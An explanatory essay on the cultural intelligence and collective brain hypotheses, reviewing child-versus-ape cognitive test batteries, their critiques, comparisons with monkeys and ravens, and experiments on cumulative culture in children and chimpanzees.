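# The cultural intelligence hypothesis and the collective brain: how much of human ability is inherited know-how

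## The claim that human success comes from inherited know-how

The cultural intelligence hypothesis and the collective brain are two ideas about why humans can do so much that other animals cannot. Both start from the observation that people learn most of what they know from others, and that a society's know-how has grown over many generations beyond what one person could work out alone. Critics accept much of this but doubt that learning from others explains more of human success than the ability to reason does.

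Humans have a wider range than any other land vertebrate, as *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) points out, and this needs explaining. People left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, and lived in almost every habitat on land by 5,000 years ago. Tropical foragers came to live on a treeless steppe where the temperature could stay at −20 °C for months. Their genes changed a little from place to place, but most of what changed was their clothing, shelter, weapons and knowledge of the local game, and the argument is about where these came from.

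### Copying, improving and combining

Individual learning is learning by one's own observation, trial and error or reasoning. Social learning is any learning that draws on other individuals or on what they leave behind, such as a finished tool. The two are usually mixed, as when an apprentice watches, tries, fails and watches again. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) treats nearly all real learning as such a hybrid.

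The hunting bow of the Central Inuit, foragers of the Canadian Arctic, shows what the two together can produce. The simple way to get a powerful bow is to make a long one from a dense, elastic wood such as yew, but the Inuit had driftwood, mainly spruce, along with horn and antler. A short bow made of these bends sharply and tends to break, and thickening it for more power only increases the stress. Boyd and colleagues describe how Inuit bowyers made the bow thin from front to back, wide near the centre and tapered towards the tips, with a backward curve that stored more energy once they had strung it. Drawing a bow stretches the side facing away from the archer and compresses the near side. Wood, horn and antler withstand compression better than stretching, so the bowyers lashed a woven web of sinew along the far side to take the tension. People elsewhere glued the sinew on, but the Inuit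 probably had no glue that would hold in the cold and damp.

Cumulative culture is know-how that people improve over generations until it exceeds what one individual could invent in a lifetime. It can build up through tinkering, which is much easier than designing from scratch. If a bow is already fairly good, a small random change has about an even chance of improving it, whereas a large change helps only if it happens to produce something close to a better design. Someone who copies a grandparent's bow keeps the grandparent's improvements and can add to them. If an animal cannot copy, its improvements are lost when it dies, and the next generation must start again.

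How far know-how accumulates depends on transmission fidelity, meaning how closely a learner's version of a skill matches the version copied. If apprentices copy badly, improvements are lost as fast as people make them. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) lists language, teaching, tolerance of learners and the simplification of steps among the things that raise fidelity. Accumulation also depends on recombination, which is making something new by joining existing ideas or components. A hunter might copy the shape of a bow from the best bowyer at home and the plaiting of the sinew from the best hunter in a neighbouring community. The resulting bow could be better than any made in the previous generation without anyone having invented anything.

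Researchers use "cumulative culture" in several senses. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) distinguish core criteria from extended ones. The core criteria are that a behaviour changes, others learn it socially, performance improves, and the cycle repeats. Some other species may meet these. The extended criteria include recombination and the splitting of one tradition into many, and as of 2018 only humans met them. The definition given above, with its lifetime test, is stricter than the core criteria, so whether cumulative culture is unique to humans depends a good deal on the definition used.

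### Skilled children and large populations

Writers often conflate two claims, the first of which, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, concerns individual children. Herrmann, Call, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues set it out in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). A human child has to learn a language from other people, a livelihood from experts, and in many societies writing and mathematics at school. The hypothesis is that humans evolved special skills for this learning, which appear early in life: learning by watching, communicating, and working out what other people want and know (theory of mind). On this view, children use these skills to absorb their group's practices, and the rest of distinctively human thinking develops mainly from that. Herrmann and colleagues accept the implication that a child who grew up outside any culture would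 develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. The hypothesis is compatible with human adults reasoning better than apes about physical things, because it concerns how that advantage develops.

The collective brain is a population of people who learn from one another, seen as a single system that stores, improves and recombines ideas. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare the people in it to neurons, because an invention no more requires a particular genius than a thought requires a particular neuron. In their account, new things come from luck, recombination and small improvements. How quickly they appear depends on how many people can learn from one another, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much learners' versions vary. Most variation is error, but learners prefer to copy successful people, so the occasional lucky mistake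 spreads while the others die out. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) illustrates this process with paper clips and dinner forks, which both went through a succession of poorer versions before one design prevailed.

It follows that the same person will seem more creative in a larger network, because there are more ideas there to combine. However, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that a population can be too connected. If everyone copies everyone, an inferior solution may spread early and improve so quickly that nobody perseveres with a better one. Their example is the electric car, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 but largely vanished from the roads after Ford's Model T arrived in 1908.

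The cultural intelligence hypothesis and the collective brain hypothesis could each be true without the other. Children might be specialised for learning from others even if a village preserved and invented as much as a nation. Large populations might invent more than small ones even if children learned from others well only because they were clever at everything. Tests on toddlers can therefore support only the first claim, and counts of tools only the second.

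A third idea, proposed in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), is that natural selection enlarged brains to store and manage learned information. On this account, the benefits of knowledge outweighed the burden of a larger brain, and larger brains held more knowledge. Under a narrow set of conditions, including accurate transmission of knowledge, this became a runaway process in the human line, with brains and knowledge each driving growth in the other. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) raises a difficulty for such theories. Group living has substantial drawbacks for primates, and the chance to swap information does not obviously explain why they put up with them.

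The names are also confusing. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, use "cultural intelligence hypothesis" for the evolutionary claim that species with more opportunities to learn socially also become better at solving problems individually. They found that zoo-living Sumatran orangutans solved problems better than Bornean orangutans, which are less sociable in the wild. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) uses "Cultural Hypothesis" for both the cultural intelligence hypothesis and the account of runaway brain growth.

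### The rival explanations

Human brains are roughly three times the size of those of the great apes, and the most direct explanation of human success is that a bigger brain does everything better. According to this general intelligence hypothesis, a bigger brain remembers more, learns and perceives faster, draws sounder inferences and plans further ahead. Tomasello and Moll (2010) infer from it that young children should differ from apes uniformly, whether the task involves counting objects or reading someone's intentions. This is a demanding reading of the hypothesis, and a defender could reply that a general advantage might take years of growth to show.

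A more specific rival explanation is the cognitive niche, an idea that the psychologist Steven Pinker takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Apart from fruit, nearly everything animals eat comes from organisms that have evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Animals evolve ways around these defences, but adaptations on either side take many generations. A creature that reasons about cause and effect can devise a trap or a way of soaking out a toxin, try it and adjust it within one lifetime, too quickly for the species it eats to evolve a defence.

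One of Pinker's examples is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon recorded among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters smoked the burrow with material from old termite nests, blocked the other exits and dug several holes without finding the armadillo. One of them then knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot with their ears to the ground. The hunter broke the vine off at the entrance, pulled it out and laid it along the surface to show where to dig. They found the animal on the next attempt. Their method combined old knowledge with improvisation.

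In Pinker's account, know-how evolved together with grammatical language and cooperation among people who are not kin, and each made the other two more valuable. Leda Cosmides and Tooby call the ability underlying know-how improvisational intelligence, in contrast to the dedicated intelligence that fits other animals to particular surroundings. Language matters so much because knowledge is what economists call a nonrival good, so someone who teaches a neighbour to fish can still fish. Social learning therefore helps in the cognitive niche by spreading the effort of a discovery over everyone who uses it. But Pinker sees no need for a primary role for cultural evolution, beyond what people ordinarily call history. Pinker's paper also cites the parkas, kayaks and harpoons of the Inuit as evidence of what a species can do by modelling causes in its head.

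### Where the two sides actually differ

Boyd and colleagues object that copying cannot make a population better adapted just by saving people the effort of learning for themselves. If a few people copy while the rest learn for themselves, the copiers get the same useful behaviour with less effort, so natural selection favours them and they become more common. Soon they are mostly copying other copiers. As the environment changes or people move, a behaviour is less likely to suit the place the more times it has been copied since someone last checked that it worked. Copying spreads until the harm from outdated information cancels the benefit of the saved effort. At that point the average person is no better off than in a population without copying.

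Social learning escapes this trap only if it helps the population produce better know-how. People can learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard, start from the last generation's improved methods, or copy whoever does best without knowing why the method works.

The logic is good, but I don't think it refutes Pinker, who also writes that language lets people build on earlier discoveries.

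Researchers still disagree about how tools improve. According to the cognitive niche view, someone works out why one bow shoots farther than another and passes the explanation on. Boyd and colleagues argue that people often copy the better archer's whole bow, including its thickness, taper and plaiting, and that the feature that matters spreads because successful archers' bows tend to have it. One way to test between these views is to ask people how their tools work.

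The sides agree on much else. Boyd and colleagues grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and theory of mind, but they deny that this is enough to explain human success. Muthukrishna and Henrich say that one condition for cumulative culture is having ancestors who were good at individual learning, since there must first be something worth copying. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) reports a related result, that social learning becomes established reliably only among agents of intermediate ability, because weak learners give others nothing dependable to copy and very strong ones have little need to copy.

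Pinker suggests that the long human childhood may serve as an apprenticeship, and cites figures showing that men in foraging societies eat more than they bring in until age 18 and don't reach peak productivity until 32. Whiten and Erdal take a middle position in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*. They find the cognitive niche "compelling, yet insufficient" and add cooperation, egalitarianism, mindreading, language and culture to it.

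### The argument in six premises

The case for inherited know-how, carried through to the comparison of people with machines, has six premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Young children differ from apes chiefly in learning from others. The main test gave children, chimpanzees and orangutans the same set of problems, and the children's clear lead was on the social ones. Research on whether other animals build on one another's discoveries bears on this too.
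2. No one can work out the know-how of even a simple foraging society alone. The test cases are stranded explorers, such as the members of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, who died where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries.
3. People often use techniques they do not understand. Fieldwork on food preparation and taboos tests this, as do experiments in which participants improve a device over several "generations".
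4. The number and connectedness of learners govern how much a society keeps and how much it invents. The evidence comes from the loss of tools in Tasmania, for which Henrich built a mathematical model, from toolkits on Pacific islands and among foragers, and from laboratory groups of different sizes.
5. New ideas are mostly recombinations, so particular inventors are largely replaceable. Patent records test the first half, and discoveries that two or more people made independently test the second.
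6. A comparison of a person with a machine must therefore say what each has inherited. Two cases put this to use: whether a child's cultural inheritance counts as training data, and whether a team of AI agents should face one person or a whole society in a comparison.

One of these premises could be false without the others being false. Even if population size had little effect on toolkits, explorers would still die for lack of local knowledge. The weakest inference is that inventors are replaceable because inventions recombine existing ideas, since combining two familiar ideas may itself take rare skill. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they have to rely on case studies without a systematic analysis of inventions, and their cases can be interpreted either way. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber when some rubber accidentally touched a hot stove, but he already knew from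 the Roxbury India Rubber Company what was wrong with ordinary rubber.

The last premise depends on a further claim by Henrich and Muthukrishna that individual cleverness is partly a product of cumulative culture. People learn tools for thinking, such as counting systems and fractions, from others. An adult's score on an arithmetic test therefore reflects both the person's own ability and the know-how they inherited.

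## Children, chimpanzees and orangutans given the same tests

If human ability comes mainly from learning from others, young children should surpass apes at that kind of learning before they surpass them at much else. To test this, Herrmann and colleagues assembled the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 short tasks, and gave it to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from starting school.

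The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and were ten years old on average. The orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesian Borneo and were six on average. Every participant did the whole battery with one experimenter, taking three to five hours spread over several days. In most tasks the experimenter sat behind a table, facing the participant through a Plexiglas window or, for some of the apes, a mesh panel. The participant chose by putting a finger through one of the holes in the window.

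### The tasks and the scores

Ten of the tasks concern the physical world and fall into three scales: space, quantities and causality. In transposition, a space task, the experimenter puts a reward under one of three cups while the participant watches, then swaps the cups. In the easiest version, the cup with the reward changes places with an empty one. In harder versions, the two empty cups then change places too, or the cup with the reward moves a second time. The participant gets one choice, so a guess would be right a third of the time.

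The other six tasks cover social learning, communication and theory of mind. In the social learning task, the experimenter shows how to get a reward out of a plastic tube, for example by shaking it, and then hands the participant a tube. Each participant gets one trial with each of three kinds of tube. Getting the reward some other way scores nothing, because the task measures whether the participant copied the method.

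Herrmann and colleagues reported these percentages of correct responses:

| Scale | Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Remember where rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Space | Follow a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Space | Follow a reward on a turning tray | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Space | Follow a reward as cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Quantities | Pick the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
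| Quantities | Pick the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Causality | Find a reward by its rattle | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Causality | Find a reward by the bump it makes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Causality | Fetch a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Causality | Pick the tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Social learning | Copy a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | Use another's cue to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
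| Communication | Point out a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Communication | Gesture to suit where the other is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Theory of mind | Follow another's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Theory of mind | See what another is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 percent and the orangutans 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 percent and the orangutans 33 percent. The effect size for species, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores associated with species, was 0.14 in the physical domain and 0.72 in the social domain. The effect in the physical domain came from the orangutans' lower scores, since the children and chimpanzees did not differ.

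Children and chimpanzees tied at 68 percent on the physical tasks overall, but their scores on individual tasks differed widely. Chimpanzees did better at following swapped cups, at adding quantities and above all at using a stick, where they succeeded three times as often as the children. The children were better at following a hidden reward and at the three causal tasks that required a judgment before touching anything. The stick task consisted of a single trial, yet it made up a quarter of the causality score. Without it, the children would lead by about 80 percent to 63 on causality and by about 73 to 67 across all the physical tasks.

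The social average also depends heavily on one task, copying a demonstrated solution. This task had only three trials but makes up a whole scale, and so a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20, which is still large. The effect sizes for the separate scales were 0.76 for social learning, 0.37 for theory of mind and 0.17 for communication, the last hardly more than for the physical domain. All three species were equally good at pointing out a hidden reward.

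The social tasks also left more room for scores to differ, because participants could succeed by guessing on only a third of them, compared with nine in ten of the physical tasks. An ape with no idea what to do would therefore score 33 or 50 percent on most physical tasks and close to zero on a social task that called for a particular action.

Even so, the children were better than the apes at copying, and this result matters most for cumulative culture. Someone who sees that a tube can be opened and then opens it another way has learned something, but the technique has not been passed on.

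Herrmann and colleagues raise another possibility. The children did better on social tasks, but also on finding food by its rattle or by the bump it made under a cloth. All of these tasks require inferring something out of sight. Humans might therefore be special in their ability to understand hidden causes in general, including other people's goals and beliefs. The researchers answer that this ability may have evolved first for understanding people and spread to objects later. The scores fit that order no better than the reverse, which would suit Pinker's account because it gives the largest role to reasoning about causes.

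### What a tie at one age can show

The physical scores fit poorly with the general intelligence hypothesis. A child of two and a half already has a much larger brain than an adult chimpanzee, so the hypothesis predicts that the child will do better on the physical tests as well as the social ones.

But a tie at one age is weaker evidence than it looks. A newborn would do worse than a grown chimpanzee on every task in the battery, and an adult human would do better on nearly all of them, so children must match chimpanzees on physical problems at some age. The informative result is that they were already far ahead on social problems at that age. A defender of general intelligence can reply that a good all-purpose learner will improve first at whatever it practises most, and toddlers spend most of their time with people.

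Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, extended the comparison over a longer stretch of childhood. They tested 48 children from Leipzig, 16 each at about two, three and four years old, and 49 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. They used nine social and five physical tasks, some of them from the 2007 set. At two, the children matched the apes on physical tasks and were ahead on social ones. By three they were ahead on both, and by four the gap was wide. The children and apes did equally well on control tasks for attention and motivation, so differences in these do not explain the children's lead.

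Between the ages of two and four, the apes barely improved, while the children's scores rose by more than 30 percent on both physical and social tasks. Wobber and colleagues also retested 44 young apes each year from 2008 to 2010, and their scores rose by an average of 9.2 percent on physical tasks and 6.1 percent on social ones. Children passed a test of understanding another's goal at two, but apes began to pass it at around seven. The apes never met the standard for copying a demonstrated action, even at eight.

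The cultural intelligence hypothesis requires this order, in which children pull ahead socially and the rest follows. Wobber and colleagues tried to show that social skills bring about the rest by looking for pairs of tasks in which no child passed one without also passing the other. They found many such pairs among the children, often with an early social skill as the apparent prerequisite, and far fewer among the apes. However, a task that nearly every child passes will look like a prerequisite for any harder task, even if the two are unrelated. Wobber and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of social skills and language. A general ability that takes several years to mature would also produce a lead on physical tasks at ages three and four, so the later results fit the general intelligence hypothesis better than the 2007 tie did.

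### Human testers and unequal childhoods

In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008), de Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten objected that the children were tested by a member of their own species and the apes were not. This hardly matters when the task is to use a stick, but it may matter a good deal when the task is to understand what the experimenter means. They also pointed out that the children received spoken instructions and sat on or next to a parent, who might unintentionally give away the answer, while the apes were alone and confined. They added that when apes learn from a familiar ape, they copy well enough to pass techniques accurately within and between groups.

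Herrmann and colleagues replied that a parent in the room or a cage around the ape would affect physical and social tasks alike, so neither could explain a gap that appeared only in the social tasks. Only the use of a human tester could explain it, but where possible they had chosen social tasks on which earlier research had found that apes did about as well with humans as with other apes. One existing study that compared human and ape demonstrators directly found no difference in what apes learned. A separate temperament test showed that the children were shyer than the apes with new people and objects, and that bolder individuals did not score better on the social tasks in any of the species. Herrmann and colleagues agreed that apes are skilled social learners, and restated their finding as a difference in preference, in which children more often follow the exact method they have seen,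 while apes often solve the problem in their own way.

The reply rules out the idea that the apes were simply ill at ease. It is weaker evidence that apes read human signals as easily as signals from their own species, since an ape can be relaxed with a person and still miss what a glance means. Wobber and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which chimpanzees followed a human's gaze less readily than another chimpanzee's. They argue that a human tester would handicap two-year-old and four-year-old apes equally, so the tester's species cannot explain why the children improved so much faster. This is a good point, although children also get better at understanding instructions between those ages.

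The design of a task can matter as much as the tester's species. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) lists experiments in which chimpanzees were better at finding hidden food when the experimenter competed for it than when the experimenter tried to help. Placing the cups farther apart also raised apes' scores. The 63 percent that chimpanzees scored for using a helpful cue therefore depends partly on the set-up. Still, an animal that understands competitors better than helpers is poorly equipped to learn from teachers, which is roughly what the cultural intelligence hypothesis says about apes.

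Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, make a broader criticism, comparing research on apes and children to early intelligence testing, in which psychologists attributed recent immigrants' low scores to heredity and ignored their unfamiliarity with American customs and the English language. In nine well-known comparisons, including the 2007 study, they find that apes and children differed in surroundings, preparation, selection, procedure or age, and usually in all five. The children in the 2007 study had lived since birth among people who pointed, looked at things together and handed objects back and forth, while most of the apes in such studies had not. Human infants take about nine months to follow a point to something nearby, and almost twice as long to follow one to something behind them, so an ape with a few minutes' exposure to pointing can hardly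 show what its species is capable of.

One of their examples shows how easily a test's procedure can create an apparent difference between species. Earlier researchers reported that one-year-old children pointed at toys they could not reach, while apes walked as close as they could to food before gesturing. But the toys were less than two metres away, and the food was six metres away. When Leavens and colleagues put food at the shorter distance for 166 chimpanzees, about half signalled from where they were, much as the children had.

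Leavens and colleagues also cite apes raised by people in human surroundings. Two of these apes, the orangutan Chantek and the chimpanzee Erika, took part in a 1997 comparison in which children outscored apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. Chantek and Erika did about as well as the children, but the researchers averaged their scores with those of apes that had grown up in institutions. According to Leavens and colleagues, every ape raised in unusually close contact with humans points. They propose long training, so that researchers judge a skill to be beyond a species only after its members have had a fair chance to learn it.

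Some of these criticisms fit the 2007 study less well than others. The children, like the apes, sat behind a Plexiglas window that separated them from the tester. The later comparison of two- to four-year-olds matched the children and apes by age. The apes were also familiar with people. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (2010), which reused the 2007 chimpanzee scores, describes them as orphans of the illegal bushmeat trade whom humans had raised together with other young apes.

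Losing a mother could itself have harmed the orphaned apes, so Wobber and colleagues compared 13 orphans with 13 mother-reared apes of the same age and sex. The orphans did no worse on social tasks and somewhat worse on physical ones. If being orphaned lowered scores, it did so on the physical tasks, where apes and children differed least.

However, the apes were not raised as the German children were, and the critics want a comparison with apes that were. Tomasello and Call (2008), answering a similar critique by Boesch, maintain that captive apes show no sign of having fewer cognitive skills than wild ones and that apes raised by humans may have more. The second claim supports Leavens and colleagues, because it implies that upbringing makes a difference. Their critique weakens the inference from "these children copy more than these apes" to "humans evolved to copy more", though the gap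 in copying remains. Leavens and colleagues accept one clear species difference, which is that apes exposed to speech from infancy do not learn to speak.

### Monkeys and ravens on the same battery

The battery may also be too coarse to detect real differences in ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. These monkeys have considerably smaller brains than apes, and their lineage split from that of apes and humans between 29 and 24 million years ago. Even so, they scored about as well as the apes on quantities, social learning and communication. Chimpanzees beat both monkey species on causality, mainly because no monkey used the stick, and beat the macaques on space. The macaques outscored both chimpanzees and orangutans on theory of mind.

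Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the social tasks may be too hard to reveal differences between monkeys and apes, because their designers drew on research into children, and that the physical tasks may be too easy. They do not conclude that macaques understand minds better than chimpanzees do. Looking where someone else looks may be little more than a reflex. In the intentions task, the experimenter tries and fails to open one of two cups, and an animal can succeed by choosing whichever cup the hand was near.

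This weakens the case against general intelligence. If the physical tasks barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, it is not very surprising that they fail to distinguish chimpanzees from toddlers. The study included only five baboons and 13 macaques, so it could also have missed real differences between monkeys and apes. The review by Schubiger and colleagues describes larger comparisons across many tasks, in which overall performance rises with brain size from lemurs and their relatives up to the great apes.

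Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which chose by pecking or pointing with the beak. They tested the birds at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. The ravens did worse than the apes on the spatial tests but nearly as well on the others, and they were as good at four months as at sixteen. Other researchers gave a similar battery to four species of parrot, which performed at chance on every scale, although parrots do well in other experiments. Pika and colleagues suspect it mattered that the people who tested the ravens had raised them from chicks, while the parrots worked with a larger group of people who had not raised them.

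They also report that young ravens start following another raven's gaze at about eight weeks, but don't follow a human's until about seven weeks after that. A researcher who used only human testers would have dated the skill about seven weeks too late. Low scores on this battery are therefore poor evidence that an animal lacks an ability. The children's very high score for copying is harder to explain away, since the monkeys copied the demonstrated method about as rarely as the apes did. In 45 attempts by ten macaques and five baboons, one baboon used a similar method once.

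If social ability is separate from other abilities, a child who does well on one social task should tend to do well on the others, whatever the child's scores on physical tasks. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010) tested this with 15 tasks and found a cluster of spatial skills in both species. The children's remaining scores formed separate physical and social clusters, while the chimpanzees' formed only one, which suggested a distinct social ability in humans. Pika and colleagues describe a reanalysis of the same data that used a stricter statistical test. It confirmed the spatial cluster but did not support the division into physical and social.

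The scores are fairly stable. Schubiger and colleagues report that chimpanzees retested two years later on 13 of the tasks did about as well overall, although they improved on four physical tasks and declined on one social task. This shows that the battery measures something lasting in an individual, which could be an ability or a habit of paying attention.

Researchers have recently used the battery mostly to study differences within a species. *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control* (2024) describes a version used with 119 free-ranging Japanese macaques. Monkeys that were better connected through grooming were better at holding back an impulsive response, but no better at the other tasks. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees* (2025) used the scores of 99 chimpanzees to study the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain.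 Neither study compared children with apes, so neither shows whether a fairer comparison would shrink the gap.

### Does social learning make a species cleverer?

Herrmann and colleagues treat social skills as a specialisation that can be more advanced than other mental abilities. Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart, in *Social learning and evolution* (2011), doubt that the two are so separate. Learning from others and learning alone both require attention, memory and the ability to hold back a first impulse. When natural selection improves these for social learning, individual learning improves too. A young animal with many skilled companions also gets more use from a brain of a given size, because it wastes less time on failed attempts, and this makes a bigger brain easier to sustain. This reasoning underlies the evolutionary version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which Forss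 and colleagues tested on zoo orangutans.

Zoos give Sumatran and Bornean orangutans similar surroundings, so a difference that persists there is more likely to be innate. The more sociable Sumatrans solved more problems, were better at inhibiting impulses, and explored objects more cautiously and less roughly.

The result fits the theory, but it is a single comparison between two species that differ in more than sociability. Food is scarcer in much of Borneo, for example, which could directly favour a brain that uses less energy. Zoo animals also have different experiences. Schubiger and colleagues list evidence that orangutans with more previous human contact are better at solving problems, so a comparison between species has to allow for each animal's history.

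If van Schaik's version is right, the children's growing lead on physical tasks at three and four is to be expected in a species with a long history of social learning, and the tie at two and a half is a passing stage. This version also drops the sharp contrast between cultural and general intelligence, because on this account social learning is one reason general intelligence evolved. It could be right even if the battery's division into physical and social tasks turned out to be artificial.

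### Are the social skills themselves learned?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers a more radical interpretation in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that culture supplies much of the machinery for learning from others, as well as what people learn with it. Most theorists assume that the machinery comes from genes. Heyes compares it to reading, which uses specialised brain circuits and feels automatic to a practised adult, even though writing is too recent for humans to have evolved an instinct for it. Children build the skill, with help, out of older abilities. Heyes thinks imitation and mindreading develop in much the same way.

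Imitation is hard because a child cannot see its own face. To copy a raised eyebrow, it must match the sight of the movement to the feeling of making it. Heyes argues that children learn this match through ordinary associative learning. Adults constantly imitate babies, so a baby that raises its eyebrows often sees raised eyebrows a moment later. Mirrors and games of moving together also pair the sight with the feeling. As evidence that mindreading is learned too, Heyes cites deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up with an early form of a new sign language that had few signs for mental states. They did poorly on tests of understanding false beliefs, but improved after learning more of these signs from younger signers.

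Heyes argues that human infants inherit a more tolerant and sociable temperament than young apes, a stronger tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general-purpose learning and memory. She considers these differences modest, but argues that they lead to very different minds in children raised among talkative adults.

The 2007 scores are consistent with both Heyes's account and that of Herrmann and colleagues, because by two and a half the children had had thirty months of being talked to, pointed at and imitated. Heyes's account also predicts that social skills would come first, since those are what a toddler's surroundings train most. The strongest evidence for an evolved specialisation would be that the skills appear at the same age and in the same form however adults treat infants. Tomasello and Call say there is no evidence that Western middle-class children differ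 from others in basic skills at very early ages, but all 105 children in the 2007 study came from one medium-sized German city.

If Heyes is right, the case for inherited know-how becomes stronger in one respect, because even the ability to learn from earlier generations would itself be learned from them. Herrmann and colleagues would be largely wrong that humans evolved special social skills. But they also observed that a child raised outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities, and this would be true to a greater extent than they supposed.

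## Whether other animals build on one another's discoveries

In the test battery, children copied a demonstrated method far more often than apes did. If accumulating know-how requires accurate copying, apes should be unable to build on one another's discoveries. Until about 2014, most researchers believed that only humans could, but later experiments and field studies have made this view harder to defend.

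### A puzzle box with three stages

*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes a box that gave a better reward at each of three stages. Sliding a door sideways released the first reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, and turning a dial let it slide further still. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while children got stickers that were larger and more attractive each time. Both sides of the box worked the same way, so two individuals could use it at once.

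The 35 children were three or four years old and came from nurseries in Fife, Scotland. They had the box for two and a half hours, in groups of up to five, and 15 reached the last stage. Among 33 chimpanzees in Texas, where each group had the box for 30 hours, one reached the last stage and four more reached the second. The capuchins, in Strasbourg, had it for 53 hours, and only two reached the second stage. In four further groups of chimpanzees, Dean and colleagues trained one female to work all three stages, but watching her did not help the others much.

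The children who got furthest had also received the most help from other children or copied them the most:

| Stage reached | Children | Received teaching | Mostly matched what they saw | Received a sticker as a gift | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| First | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Children told one another what to do 23 times, for instance to push a particular button, and gave away stickers 215 times. No chimpanzee or capuchin did anything comparable. Chimpanzee mothers took extracted food from their young more often than the young took food from them. Only the children usually repeated the move they had just seen instead of trying a different one.

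Dean and colleagues considered other explanations for the animals' failure, but none fitted the data. Thieves might have taken the rewards, dominant animals might have kept the rest away, low-ranking inventors might have gone unnoticed, or animals might have stopped exploring once they had found the carrot. Individuals that got further in fact lost more rewards to thieves, presumably because they had more to steal.

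It is less clear that the help caused the children's success. Commentators including the anthropologist Clark Barrett, quoted in AFP's *Is sharing the key to advanced society?* (2012), suggested that "unmeasured third variables" might explain both the help and the success. Dean and colleagues reply that a clever child might copy more and also get further, but that this cannot explain why other children taught that child or gave it stickers. I don't think this settles the matter, because the 15 children who reached the last stage came from only five of the eight groups. A group with one quick child has more to teach and more stickers to give away, so help and success would rise together even if the help did little.

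Horner, one of the critics of the test battery, points out in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* that the children were not working for food, and doubts that they would have shared sweets as readily. This weakens the comparison of generosity, but it does not explain why so few chimpanzees got past the carrot stage. In each of the five successful groups, at least one child also had to find the last step without anyone to copy. The box therefore tested invention as well as social learning, and Pinker could reasonably cite part of the result as support for his view.

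Teaching may not be entirely absent in chimpanzees either. *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* (Hernandez-Aguilar, 2026) reports 33 tool transfers in about 15 hours of camera-trap footage from Dindefelo in Senegal, where chimpanzees fish for algae and termites and dip for ants. Most were between mothers and their offspring. After a transfer, the first owner spent less time using tools and the recipient spent more. This fits a common definition of teaching, in which the teacher gives something up and the learner benefits. However, in most of the transfers the recipient took the tool from a tolerant owner or picked it up after the owner had abandoned it, which is far less active than giving instructions.

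### Reinventing instead of copying

Wild chimpanzees have local traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones in some communities but not in others. *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) proposes that such traditions can arise without apes copying techniques. A species' zone of latent solutions is the range of behaviours that individual members can invent on their own under suitable conditions. A young chimpanzee might learn from following its mother where the nuts are and that stones have something to do with them, then work out for itself how to crack them. On this hypothesis, ape cultures consist largely or entirely of such reinventions, and only humans copy know-how.

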